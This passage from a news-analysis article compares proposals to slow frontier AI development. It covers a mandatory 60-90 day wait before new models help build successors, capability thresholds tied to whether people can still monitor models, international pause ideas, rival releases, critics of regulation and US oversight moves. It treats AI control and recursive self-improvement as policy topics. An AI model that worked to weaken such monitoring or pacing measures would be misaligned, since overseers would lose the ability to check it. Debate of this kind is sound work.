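- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
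- New models would have to wait 60 to 90 days before they could help build their successors.
- Regulators could block the training or release of models above set levels of ability if their safeguards were inadequate.

OpenAI has proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, rather than a fixed wait. It made the proposal on 30 November, eight days after Pachocki called for a shared limit, in an essay credited to Altman and Greg Brockman. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the main test at the first one would be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI prefers to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

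A fixed wait is easy to check if inspectors can see when training ended and when staff began using the model. But it allows larger steps as progress speeds up, as Anthropic's reporting schedule does. A capability limit works however fast progress is, but everyone has to agree on how to measure ability, and perplexity doesn't capture gains from post-training. A law could combine the two, as Amodei's last two principles would.

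Both companies expect to fall behind if they act alone. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on arms-control treaties, and said all the leading laboratories would need to take part, according to Scientific American. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was open to a voluntary pause with rivals, but that agreement might be hard to reach. More than 1,000 technology workers had already signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI says its September stop came "at a real competitive cost".

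### Competitors and the US government

Rivals kept announcing new models during that stop. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although ETV Bharat reports that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

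OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that both companies said they meant to slow frontier work, not stop it. It also reports that Anthropic's shares, newly listed on the Nasdaq, rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence of what caused the rise, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

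Critics of Amodei's plan point to Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. This is a good reason for a wait to bind every developer, and it is why Amodei wants a law. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the law itself, arguing that the regulator would become a single point of failure, with nobody checking the officials who could order a halt, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect the incumbents. Allowing an agency to extend the wait would give it considerable power, but a fixed minimum period leaves officials less discretion than Amodei's fifth principle, which would require them to judge whether safeguards are good enough.

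In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the plan's required risk reports and tests would have any force, because a company could choose to satisfy their wording without their substance. He adds that the laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it.

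Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days is a sixth to a half of that lead, but the companies would lose less time than that because they could keep training models and using older ones for research. The losses could add up over several generations. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and that other measures, such as tighter controls on chip exports, could manage the risk.

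The US government has supported oversight more than delay. Siegler reported that in August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. In September it announced an incident hotline with China, and six technology companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. That month President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Amodei's waiting period would need an act of Congress, where Democrats take control in January 2027.
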